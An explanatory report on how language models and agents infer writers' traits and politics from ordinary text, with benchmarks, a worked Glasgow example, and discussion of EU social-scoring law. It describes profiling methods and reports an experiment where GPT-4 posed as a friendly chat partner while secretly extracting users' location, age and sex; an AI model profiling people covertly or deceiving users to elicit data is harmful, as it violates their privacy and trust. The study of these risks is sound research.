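# How well language models infer personal traits, and what bans on social scoring can do about it

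## What trait inference and social scoring are

Trait inference means estimating a personal characteristic that someone has not stated, based on what they wrote or did. Social scoring means rating or classifying people by their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse because of the rating. Either can happen without the other, but social scoring can use trait inference. For example, anyone who wants to rate strangers for reliability needs a way to estimate it, and large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now estimate many personal traits from ordinary text. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act bans social scoring, but the ban covers less than the everyday meaning of the phrase.

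*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment on the discussion site Reddit that complains about a nasty intersection on the writer's way to work, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city. When given the comment, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered Melbourne, citing the hook turn, a right turn from the left-hand lane that drivers use mostly in that city. A reader from Melbourne would have worked it out too, but a program can do the same for every comment a person has ever posted, and for everyone else on the site.

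Some traits are easier to check than others. Age, sex, income, education and home town are demographic facts with right answers, even when a person keeps them private. Political views are a little harder to check, though most people can name a party or a side. Personality is harder still. Psychologists usually describe it with the "Big Five" traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and a person's score on any of them comes only from a questionnaire or somebody's judgement.

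Vulnerabilities are conditions or circumstances that make a person easier to harm or exploit, such as addiction, illness or debt. Pregnancy can also be one. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) describes how a large US retailer used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them well-timed offers. The paper notes that vouchers for maternity clothes could lead an unmarried woman's family to believe she was pregnant, even if the prediction were wrong.

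European data protection law calls much of this profiling, which Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person.

### How researchers measure accuracy

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing a model's estimates with answers they treat as correct, called the ground truth. What the result means depends on where those answers come from. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took its answers from members of a debating site who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. Staab and colleagues read 520 Reddit profiles and wrote down what they could deduce, so a model scores well on their test by agreeing with a careful human reader, who may be mistaken.

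For traits that come in degrees, the usual measure of accuracy is the correlation, r, where 0 means the estimates do not track the trait at all and 1 means they track it perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of variation that the estimates and the trait have in common, so an r of 0.40 means an overlap of 16%, as *Toward Psychoinformatics* calculates. If both estimates and true scores follow a bell curve, an r of 0.40 puts a person on the correct side of average about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

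Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's first guess is right. If a model names the correct city for 70 of 100 people, its top-1 accuracy is 70%. If the correct city is among its three best guesses for 85 of them, its top-3 accuracy is 85%. The same percentage can be poor or impressive depending on the number of options, because random guessing is right half the time with two options but almost never when the options are all the world's cities.

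Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, with every class weighted equally, so a model can't score well just by putting everyone in the largest class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (of the people the model put in the class, the share who belong there) and recall (of the people who belong there, the share the model found), so it is low if either one is low. If a model labels everyone a Democrat in a group of 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans, 90% of its labels are right, but its F1 is 0.95 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans, which gives a macro F1 of 0.47. Random guessing between two classes of equal size gives about 0.5.

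### Facebook Likes and Cambridge Analytica

Trait inference is older than language models. The study that made it famous, by Kosinski and colleagues, used 58,466 American volunteers who had installed a Facebook app, filled in questionnaires and shared their profiles. The researchers built a table of users against 55,814 Likes, which are marks of approval for pages and posts, and compressed it to 100 columns that captured which Likes tend to occur together. They fitted a simple regression to predict each trait from those columns and tested it on users left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness and 0.17 for satisfaction with life.

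Few of the Likes that helped predict a trait were obviously related to it. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the study labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay group, and one of the best predictors of high intelligence was a Like for curly fries. Avoiding obviously revealing pages would therefore have protected few users.

The best-known numbers in the study are AUC (area under the curve) values of 0.88 for telling gay from heterosexual men, 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans, and 0.95 for African Americans from white Americans. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks two people correctly when it gets one from each group. It is easy to misread as the share of people the model would label correctly, which also depends on the base rate, or how common the trait is. Gay men made up 4.3% of the men in the sample. An AUC of 0.88 allows, roughly, a cut-off that catches 80% of gay men and wrongly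 flags 20% of heterosexual men. Among 1,000 men from such a sample, that cut-off would flag 34 gay men and 191 heterosexual ones.

Kosinski and colleagues observed that the model's correlation of 0.43 for openness was close to the correlation between the same people's scores when they took the questionnaire twice. But that second correlation was only 0.50, so the model's result looks strong partly because the questionnaire is inconsistent.

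Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou and colleagues, 2015) compared computers' judgements with those of people's friends. The study used a 100-item personality questionnaire, completed by 86,220 volunteers, as ground truth. Estimates from Likes correlated with the questionnaire at 0.56, and the judgements of Facebook friends at 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge, the computer needed ten Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227. The computer's advantage over friends on this measure was small. By the bell-curve reckoning above, it would place someone on the correct side of average about 69 times in 100, and the friend 66. One objection is that the questionnaire records only what people think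 of themselves. The study partly answers this, because the computer's estimates were also better than friends' judgements at predicting outcomes such as substance use and physical health.

Later work has reported weaker predictions. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between digital traces and the Big Five personality traits. Income was about as predictable. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported a correlation of up to 0.43 using Likes and status updates.

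Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, bought personality estimates of this kind. In 2014 its parent company, SCL Elections, signed a contract with a firm run by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. Kogan's Facebook app paid people a small fee to answer a personality survey and collected their Likes and those of their friends, who had never opened the app. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged in 2019 that the app had reached 250,000 to 270,000 American users and, through them, 50 to 65 million friends. The survey answers were used to train an algorithm that turned Likes into personality scores, and the company matched the scores to voter records.

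The affair became public in 2018, and many people feared that psychological profiling had manipulated voters. The evidence for that is thin. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined the company's seized computers and found mostly ordinary open-source tools. The ICO (2020) judged in its closing letter that accuracy on people outside the training data was "likely much lower", and reported that some of the company's staff had doubts too. It could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, went into a specific part of a campaign. It did rule out their use in the Brexit referendum, because Kogan's data covered American voters.

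Kogan (2018), who had every reason to play the data down, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Dr Aleksandr Kogan* that about 30 million profiles had gone to SCL and that there was "almost no chance" they could have helped a campaign. He estimated that the app got all five traits right for 1% of users and all five wrong for about 6%, according to *Cambridge Analytica Quiz Designer Apologizes For Data Mining Role* (Courthouse News). Hersh (2018), a political scientist who studies campaign databases, reached a similar view from outside the firm. In *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh*, he noted that campaign models predicting which voters are black or Hispanic are wrong 25–30% of the time, and that personality ought to be much harder to predict than race. He had seen no evidence that the firm's targeting worked, but expressed "a high degree of uncertainty" about his scepticism because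 so little of what the firm did was public.

So the affair is poor evidence that profiling wins elections, though it is good evidence that one company could attach an inferred personality to tens of millions of named people without their knowledge. The legal case concerned how Kogan and the company got the data. The FTC alleged that the app had falsely promised not to collect identifying information about its users. Facebook's $5 billion penalty settled claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order.

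### From a trained classifier to a written request

Kogan's project needed an app, a survey, a fee for every respondent and a large set of people whose answers were already known. The resulting model could only turn Facebook Likes into personality scores. Anyone who wanted to predict income from emails would have had to start again.

To infer someone's traits with a general-purpose model, a user pastes in some text and asks. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for Big Five scores based on people's Facebook status updates. They worked zero-shot, giving the models an instruction but no training examples. Staab and colleagues point out that a would-be profiler no longer has to collect a large dataset and train a model on it. Lee and colleagues similarly write that profiling used to be the work of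 data experts and now takes "simple prompts".

Trait inference is a latent capability, something a language model can do on request although nobody built or trained it for the purpose. A model that learns to predict text from across the web also learns which expressions are typical of which places, ages and political parties, and it can apply that knowledge to a stranger's comments. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed correct inference of private information among the risks a year before ChatGPT appeared. Profiling has since become cheap. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a language model that can search the web and work through several steps by itself, which compiled a profile of a named person within ten minutes for under $3.

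Anyone who trained a classifier to infer traits needed a dataset labelled with known answers, and could use it to measure how often the classifier was wrong. A recruiter who asks a chatbot whether an applicant seems conscientious needs no such dataset, but gets a fluent reply with no error rate, and may never find out that it is missing.

### Forbidding a use or restricting an ability

An estimate of someone's traits has little effect on them until somebody acts on it. Suppose a letting agency has a chatbot read applicants' public posts and rate each applicant from 1 to 10 as a prospective tenant, then turns away everyone below 5. The chatbot infers traits to produce the ratings. Rejecting applicants because of their ratings is social scoring in the ordinary sense, though whether it would breach the EU ban depends on the conditions in the AI Act. Social scoring can also happen without trait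 inference, as when an authority ranks residents by their recorded fines and unpaid bills.

A lawmaker who dislikes the agency's practice can target the refusals or the chatbot's ability to produce the ratings. A use-based ban targets the refusals, because it forbids certain uses of a technology without changing its abilities. Restricting the ability would mean changing what models can do or who can get them to do it.

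*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes misuse as a chain in which somebody acquires a capability and misuses it, harm follows, and others respond. Intervention is possible at each step. Intervening early prevents more harm, but it risks an unfavourable "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a restriction reduces legitimate use more than misuse. The paper argues that restrictions on capabilities are justified when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene.

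Trait inference does badly on the last of these conditions. A model needs the same knowledge to connect hook turns with Melbourne as it does to tell a tourist how to drive there. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), experts raised the same difficulty of isolating specific capabilities. Some of them expected capability restrictions to do less against discrimination than against, for example, biological weapons, because discrimination does not depend on advanced abilities.

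Anderljung and Hazell count a company's own usage limits, such as filters that block certain requests, as interventions on capability. That is reasonable, since a filter changes what a user can get out of the model. A legal ban on a use doesn't change the model, so the letting agency's chatbot could still produce ratings. The ban would work only if the agency obeyed it or somebody caught the agency breaking it.

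Such scoring may be hard to detect. Kosinski and colleagues warned in 2013 that others could predict the traits of large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge, and a tenant rejected because of a score sees only the rejection. The question is how far a ban on social scoring can contain an ability that every general-purpose model has, and how much must be done through limits built into the models or rules on data, inferences and decisions.

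## How a general language model infers facts about a writer

Staab and colleagues wrote a prompt for profiling writers that later studies have reused. They told the model that it was an expert investigator, proposed a guessing game, pasted in one person's dated comments, and asked it to reason step by step and then list its three best guesses for each trait. The model answers with a few sentences of reasoning and a ranked list. Its parameters don't change, so the same model can still do unrelated tasks such as translation.

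### A worked example

Here is an invented writer, who posts three comments on a forum in August 2026 under a pseudonym:

- "P1 drop-off went fine, I was the one in tears."
- "Just off nights at the Queen Elizabeth and it's my turn to wash the close."
- "We were the last year to sit Standard Grades and nobody has ever asked about mine."

The comments don't name a city, but they contain several clues. P1 is the term for the first year of primary school in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Standard Grades were Scottish exams, which makes Northern Ireland unlikely. People in Glasgow call the shared stairwell of a tenement a close, and the city has a large hospital called the Queen Elizabeth. Birmingham has one too, so the hospital alone wouldn't identify the city. Together, the clues make Glasgow the obvious first guess.

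Pupils sat the last Standard Grades in 2013, mostly at 15 or 16, so the writer is now 28 or 29. Having a child starting school is consistent with that age.

For occupation, the model might guess nurse, then healthcare assistant, then porter, given who usually works nights in a hospital. It would probably guess that the writer is female, based on "nurse" and the tears at the school gate. If the writer is a male porter, the model has the city and age right but the sex wrong, and his job is only its third guess, yet it would give all four answers in equally fluent prose.

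The reasons a model gives are only a partial guide to which of its answers to trust. Some can be checked, such as the date Standard Grades ended. But *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models often give convincing but spurious accounts of how they reached an answer. A reader can't tell from the reply whether the model would still have said "female" without the mention of tears.

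### The first systematic test

In 2023, Staab and colleagues gave their instruction to nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Their test set, PersonalReddit, holds 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016. The comments come from 381 communities that the researchers picked because users there were likely to reveal personal information.

The two researchers who labelled the profiles looked for eight traits. They rated each deduction from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it had been, and they could use a search engine for the hardest ones. The test used the 1,066 deductions that they were at least "quite certain" of. GPT-4's first guess matched theirs in 85.5% of cases, and one of its three guesses did in 95.2%. Its accuracy varied a good deal by trait:

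| Trait | Form of the answer | GPT-4's first guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | one of two options | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | free text | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | one of four options | 91.5% |
| Current location | free text | 86.2% |
| Age | within five years | 78.3% |
| Occupation | free text | 71.6% |
| Education | one of six levels | 67.8% |
| Income | one of five bands | 62.5% |

The income figure rests on only 40 cases.

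The models mostly did worse on cases that people found harder, except at difficulty 4. On the five traits with results by difficulty, GPT-4 scored 85% at level 1, 78% at levels 2 and 3, 84% at level 4 and 69% at level 5. Many level 4 cases require a person to look something up, such as the name of a local drink, but a model trained on much of the web often doesn't need to. Level 3 cases require more reasoning.

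The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which replaced every place, date, age, organisation and number it detected with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The anonymiser reduced accuracy most when the writer had stated the fact outright, and only by less than eight points in the hardest cases.

Two people spent a week of eight-hour days on the labelling, 112 hours in total. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. At $20 an hour the human work would have cost about $2,250, so Staab and colleagues report that the model was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it ran eight queries in parallel, and the people were also rating their own certainty and producing the answers used to score the model. Even if the true ratios were ten times smaller, more people could afford to profile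 a whole forum with the model than with human labellers.

The study has no accuracy figure for people because it used the labellers' deductions as the ground truth. The closest measure comes from a second labeller, who went over about a quarter of the data. Where both labellers were at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 traits, or 90%. GPT-4 agreed with the first labeller almost as often as the second labeller did, and it scored 92.7% on the 222 traits where both labellers agreed.

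In another experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 act as a friendly chat partner while secretly trying to find out the user's home, age and sex. For ethical reasons, other copies of GPT-4 played the users, with invented profiles and instructions to reveal nothing directly. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59% of the time overall. For sex, they were right 68% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

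### Newer tests and agents

PersonalReddit holds real people's data, so its makers kept it private. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) uses invented people instead. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each covering the same eight traits and describing the person's writing style. Model-driven characters with those profiles then commented on one another's posts in 103 threads, producing the 7,823 comments in the SynthPAI dataset. Forty people who saw these comments mixed with real ones from Reddit told them apart 51.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

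GPT-4 scored 76% on SynthPAI, about ten points below its score on real profiles. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to real people sometimes stating their age or city outright, which the invented people were instructed not to do. They tested 18 models, which ranked in much the same order as on real data.

By September 2026, a tool could identify the posts behind its guesses about a person's traits. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o goes through a person's posts one at a time and stores the people, places and activities in them as a network. For each trait, the system retrieves the relevant part of the network and generates a guess with citations, which it traces back to particular posts. It scored 86.7% on SynthPAI and 84.6% on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit histories from users who had given their age or sex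 in the tag beside their username. The PANDORA test covered only those two traits, for 208 users with a total of 93,591 comments.

GraphProfiler did not have the best score in either comparison. The single prompt from 2023, run on the same GPT-4o, reached 88.7% on SynthPAI and 92.1% on PANDORA. It failed for seven PANDORA users whose histories were too long for the model to process at once, while GraphProfiler returned an answer for everyone. Although GPT-4o is an older model, it is still a strong profiler with one prompt, and GraphProfiler's contribution is the citations.

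For half of the PANDORA age predictions, these citations covered 2.6% or less of the person's posts, and the median for sex was 3.1%. Khan and colleagues took 30 users whose traits the system had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts and ran the system again. Accuracy fell from 100% to 73.3%, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of posts at random. The cited posts were more informative than random ones, but most predictions stayed correct without them because long histories repeat the same clues, so someone who deletes the most revealing 3% of their comments is still fairly easy to profile.

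Models can also infer traits from photographs, and from posts that reveal nothing on their own. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a benchmark for such cases, with 50 invented users, 500 posts and 1,569 images. Nearly two thirds of the leaked traits in it can be inferred only by combining several posts. The paper also introduces an agent called Argus, which skims all of a person's posts, writes down tentative hypotheses and checks them by reading text in images, searching the web and consulting maps. For instance, a restaurant photo might suggest a neighbourhood, and a later post about a commute might narrow it down to a few streets. Argus keeps hypotheses without enough support open until it finds another clue.

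Peng and colleagues designed the Privacy Exposure Score to treat exposing an exact address as worse than exposing a city. Each leaked trait in the benchmark has a sensitivity s from 1 to 5, and each guess earns a mark g from 0 to 1 for how detailed and correct it is. The score is Σ(g × s) / Σs. Suppose a user leaks a home address (s = 5) and a hobby (s = 1). A method that finds only the city (g = 0.5) and gets the hobby exactly right (g = 1) scores (0.5 × 5 + 1 × 1) / 6, or 0.58, although both guesses were at least roughly right.

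Argus had an exposure score of 0.55, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary agent with the same tools and 0.22 for a model that saw only the text. Argus got 71% of the leaked traits at least roughly right. When the researchers removed its checking step, that share rose to 74%, but the exposure score fell to 0.50 because the agent guessed more freely and less precisely. A profiler who cares about precision therefore has a reason to make the agent cautious.

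### How test sets can flatter the results

The 85.5% accuracy on PersonalReddit covers only traits that a human reader could deduce. The 520 profiles and eight traits gave 4,160 possible questions, and the test used 1,066 of them, about a quarter. For the rest, the labellers had found nothing, or too little to be confident. A letting agent who asks a chatbot about an applicant will want answers in those cases too and will usually get them, but the study did not measure how often they would be right.

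SynthPAI has a similar filter and a subtler one. Its invented commenters were told to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles. GPT-4 then tagged the traits that each comment revealed, a person reviewed the tags, and the researchers kept only the labels that matched the writer's profile, which left 1,110 of a possible 2,400. This process would probably remove the male porter from the worked example, whom the model was bound to get wrong, because a tagger would write "female" and contradict his profile. The characters also post less than real Reddit users and write much shorter comments, according to *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025).

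Scores also depend on the marking rules. Staab and colleagues did not count "Ohio" as correct for someone from Cleveland. Khan and colleagues accepted a correct region in place of a city, and an age range that contained the true age. Their comparison also used a subset of 700 SynthPAI labels. Essentially the same instruction scored 76% with GPT-4 in one paper and 88.7% with GPT-4o in another. Some of that gain comes from the better model and some from the marking and the choice of questions, but the published figures don't show how much comes from each.

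Tests on people who stated their own traits avoid some of these problems. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and surveyed them on their age, gender and country. They removed the messages in which people described themselves, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to infer each user's three traits. Its F1 scores, weighted by class size, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

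The model can still infer traits from real histories, but less accurately for some groups. It correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men and 50% of the women. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

With less text the results are much weaker. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model, one real chatbot conversation at a time and asked it to infer seven traits of the user. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. On education it scored only 33, against 60 for always guessing the most common group. The researchers switched off the model's extended reasoning to save computing costs, which may have lowered its scores, but the amount of text probably explains more of the difference. Zaman and Garimella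 found most of the signal for gender and country in the first 5% of a user's history, but their users averaged about a thousand messages each, so 5% was about fifty messages.

As of 2026, few studies combine ordinary writing with independently recorded facts about the writer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study in which six leading models misjudged an author's age. It notes that earlier work used scraped or synthetic text, with labels that came from the writers themselves or from a model.

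### The model's picture of its user

In all of these tests, somebody asked the model to infer the trait. A chatbot may also hold information about its user's traits when nobody asks, and researchers have looked for this information inside the model.

Each layer of a language model turns every word or part of a word in a text into a list of numbers, called activations. Llama-2-Chat-13B, the open-weight model that Chen and colleagues studied, has 5,120 activations per word at each layer. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to those numbers. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, for instance that the user is over 64. If a probe predicts a trait well on conversations that were not used to fit it, the activations contain information about that trait in an easily accessible form.

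Chen and colleagues had language models play users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes in 13,900 conversations. The best probes of the chatbot's activations identified the user's trait correctly 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the trait. The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction that a probe had associated with a particular trait, such as low social class. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the push towards low social class, it replied that there were no direct flights.

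They also built a dashboard that showed the probes' readings to 19 people while they chatted. After six exchanges, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across the full conversations, the readings were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). Most of the participants were students or researchers, so the figures may not apply to other users.

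The probes' high scores are weak evidence of what the model had worked out, because the role-played users wrote in such recognisable ways. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a reanalysis in which a classifier that saw only the words of the conversations did almost as well as the probes. Both scored 98% for age, and for gender the classifier scored 92% and the probes 94%. In the real conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues used, probes on two smaller models did only a little better than simple guessing. Their best scores were around 0.7, where random guessing between two equal groups gives 0.5.

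The change in the chatbot's flight advice is separate evidence that the reanalysis of the probe scores doesn't affect, because it came from altering a direction inside the model. It is less clear what that direction represents. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), which uses similar probes for a model's assumptions about its user, warns that the directions may capture features of the language that only correlate with the assumption. *It's How You Ask* (2026) offers some support for this. In a small Llama model, probes could distinguish gender-associated wording with over 96% accuracy, but could identify the gender of the name at the end of a message at most 72% of the time. The model seems to represent a person's way of writing much more strongly than their stated identity.

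*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (September 2026) describes how to compress the information about a user in a model's activations into a short "user vector" with little loss, for three open-weight models. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (November 2026) examines the running memory that some models keep as they work through a text. Using a sample of under 0.2% of that memory, and without seeing the text, a predictor estimated the ages of SynthPAI's 300 authors with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age every time. A company that deletes its users' messages but keeps such intermediate data may therefore still hold information about their traits.

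### Why nobody has to train for it

Language models learn to infer traits as they learn to predict text, because knowing what sort of person is writing helps them predict the next word. For example, a Scottish word is more likely after "P1 drop-off went fine" than after "kindergarten drop-off went fine". Training therefore favours anything in the model that tracks a writer's origin, age or job, as long as it improves the model's predictions.

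Several results fit this account. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 census records of immigrants living in New York and, without providing examples, asked it to guess one entry in each record from a few others, such as a person's income from their job, neighbourhood, sex, marital status and citizenship. For income, sex and place of birth, it nearly matched a conventional classifier trained on about 100,000 such records. The records contain no slang or school terms, so GPT-4 must have used what it had already learned about the population. It also correctly identified the sex of 90.2% of 1,900 people from their tweets, which came from a 2018 author-profiling competition. The best specialised system in the competition had scored 82.2%, on a different sample.

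To check whether GPT-4 had simply seen the Reddit comments in training and remembered who wrote them, the researchers gave several of the models the beginnings of 720 comments and asked for the rest. The models could reproduce only web addresses, well-known jokes and a few similar scraps.

Much simpler tools can also find the signal. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used a small program to convert over a million Reddit comments into numbers, then fitted basic classifiers to them. Compared with always guessing the larger group, the classifiers' macro F1 was about 0.25 higher for gender, being American and being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 higher for personality types. These averages are on the high side because the researchers first searched for communities where prediction looked promising, and because some comments stated the trait outright.

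Models also get better at inferring traits as they improve in general, so a developer who makes a model more capable will probably make it better at inferring traits, even without intending to. Llama 2's accuracy on PersonalReddit rose from 51% in its smallest version to 66% in its largest. On SynthPAI, Yukhymenko and colleagues found that larger models beat smaller ones within every family and newer generations beat older ones.

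A model also learns stereotypes from its general training. Zaman and Garimella reviewed 600 of their model's explanations and found that it treated questions about Linux or software engineering as a sign that the writer was a man, and fluent English without local slang as a sign that the writer was American. It also associated technical skill with being Western and an interest in current technology with being young. These associations would lead it to misjudge the gender, age and location of a 50-year-old woman who writes software in Lagos.

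## Inferring political views from everyday text

A person's politics are usually harder to infer from a comment than their home town, and were not among the eight traits that Staab and colleagues tested. Someone who complains about hook turns almost certainly lives in Melbourne, but people of any political view might complain about the price of petrol. Lee and colleagues tested whether language models can tell Republicans from Democrats, including from text that isn't about politics.

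### Two groups of American partisans

The first group came from Debate.org, a site where members argued for or against propositions in 23 categories, such as politics, religion and music. Of the members who stated a party on their profiles, 1,776 were Republicans and 1,735 were Democrats. Together they posted 22,265 arguments.

Reddit profiles don't state a party, so the researchers inferred it from the partisan forum where a person's comments were well received. In September 2024 they collected comments from r/Conservative and r/democrats and dropped anyone whose comments had a negative average score there. They sampled 1,000 people from each forum and gathered up to 100 recent comments by each person from the rest of Reddit. Removing comments that were too short or too long left 1,992 people. To check the labels, five of the researchers guessed the writers' side from 50 comments in the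 two forums and were right 85% of the time on average.

The two models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open-weight model. Each model had to choose Republican or Democratic for each text and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. A text was everything a person had argued in one debate or, on Reddit, everything they had written in one forum, because individual comments are short.

The models inferred political views from a single text only somewhat better than random guessing, which gives a macro F1 of 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.62 and 0.53. The guesses GPT-4o rated with the least confidence were about as good as chance, while those it rated with the most confidence scored above 0.8.

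### Combining guesses by confidence

Each person had written several texts, about six on average on Debate.org and 23 on Reddit, so the researchers could combine the guesses. They compared three ways of doing it. Suppose a model makes these guesses about an invented Reddit user:

| Forum topic | Guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Baking | Democratic | 1 |
| Football | Democratic | 1 |
| Television | Democratic | 2 |
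| Personal finance | Republican | 3 |
| Cars | Republican | 4 |

A majority vote ignores confidence and labels the user a Democrat, by three guesses to two. The confidence-weighted method counts a Republican guess as 1 and a Democratic guess as 0, then averages them, weighted by confidence rating. Here the average is (3 + 4) / (1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4), or 0.64, which rounds to 1, so the label is Republican. The maximum-confidence method takes a majority vote among only the guesses with the highest rating. Here only the guess about cars has that rating, so the label is again Republican.

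The maximum-confidence method did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, site and type of text. With it, GPT-4o scored 0.83 per Reddit user from political text and 0.80 from non-political text, up from 0.61 for single non-political texts. The two groups were the same size, so a score of 0.80 means it labelled roughly four people in five correctly. On Debate.org, where people had written fewer texts, it scored 0.75 from political text and 0.69 from non-political text.

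A profiler can therefore infer someone's political views fairly well from mostly uninformative texts, if there are enough of them. On Debate.org, the maximum-confidence method used only about 30% of a person's non-political texts. But one confident mistake, perhaps about a sarcastic comment, can decide the method's result.

Lee and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on four fifths of the data and tested all the methods on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. The table gives the macro F1 per person:

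| Texts | Best trained classifier | GPT-4o, majority vote | GPT-4o, using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, non-political | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Debate.org, political | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Reddit, non-political | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Reddit, political | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

GPT-4o's scores are lower here than on the full data, apparently because each test set held only about a fifth of a person's texts. The trained classifiers combined their guesses only by majority vote, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-4o's majority vote. On that basis, GPT-4o leads by only 0.02 to 0.03 on non-political text but by much more on political text. GPT-4o also had no training examples for the task, whereas the classifiers learned from thousands of texts by people whose party was known.

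### Which topics and words reveal most

On Debate.org, religion was almost as revealing as politics. GPT-4o scored 0.74 from text about religion, 0.70 from science and 0.69 from health. Sports, music, fashion and films revealed less. The same topics tended to be easy or hard for both models, with a correlation between their scores by topic of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit.

GPT-4o inferred political views better on topics whose texts resembled political ones (r = 0.57 on Debate.org) and on topics that attracted many of the people who debated politics (r = 0.63). The first result is unsurprising, since an argument about abortion can appear under health. The second may mean that politically active people use the same vocabulary when they discuss other subjects. The two explanations are hard to separate, because these people also help to make a topic's texts sound political.

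The researchers also averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts containing a given word. In Reddit's car forums, the average was low for "car" but high for "Tesla". It was also high for "Taylor Swift" in the music forums and "boomer" in the entertainment forums. "Tesla", "Taylor Swift" and "boomer" aren't political terms, but each has picked up political associations in the United States, in Tesla's case largely through its chief executive, Elon Musk.

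Some of these words are more common on one side. Democrats wrote "Taylor Swift", "EV" and "Rivian" (another electric vehicle maker) far more often than Republicans did. But both sides used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally, and these were among the most informative words, so the model must also have used what people said about them. Associations like Tesla's can change within a few years, so a model that learned them from older text may misread newer comments.

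Some of the text counted as non-political came from forums with political themes. GPT-4o had sorted the Reddit forums into topics by their descriptions, and it put MarchAgainstNazis under society, climateskeptics under science and Jordan_Peterson_Memes under humour. For a stricter test, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise political text and removed whatever it flagged from the non-political set. GPT-4o's score per Reddit user then fell from 0.80 to 0.72. Llama, the weaker model in most of the other tests, scored 0.75. The classifier was unreliable on Reddit, with a macro F1 of 0.67, so some political text probably remained, and the score for comments with no political content may be lower still.

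Even so, 0.72 is well above chance for text that most people would not expect to reveal their vote. The AI Act bans deducing political opinions from biometric data, such as faces, but the ban does not cover text such as a comment about cars.

### People who are not clear partisans

Everyone in the study had publicly chosen a side. The Debate.org members had announced their party, and the Reddit users had taken part in a partisan forum without being voted down. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such people are more willing than average to signal their politics. This kind of selection can greatly affect accuracy. *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (Schneider, Steuber and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 finding by Cohen and Ruths that methods with over 90% accuracy on carefully selected users fell to about 65% on other users of the same network.

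The models also had only two answers to choose from. If a third of a group supports neither party, a model that must pick one will mislabel that entire third. Even if it labels 80% of the partisans correctly, it labels only 53% of the whole group correctly.

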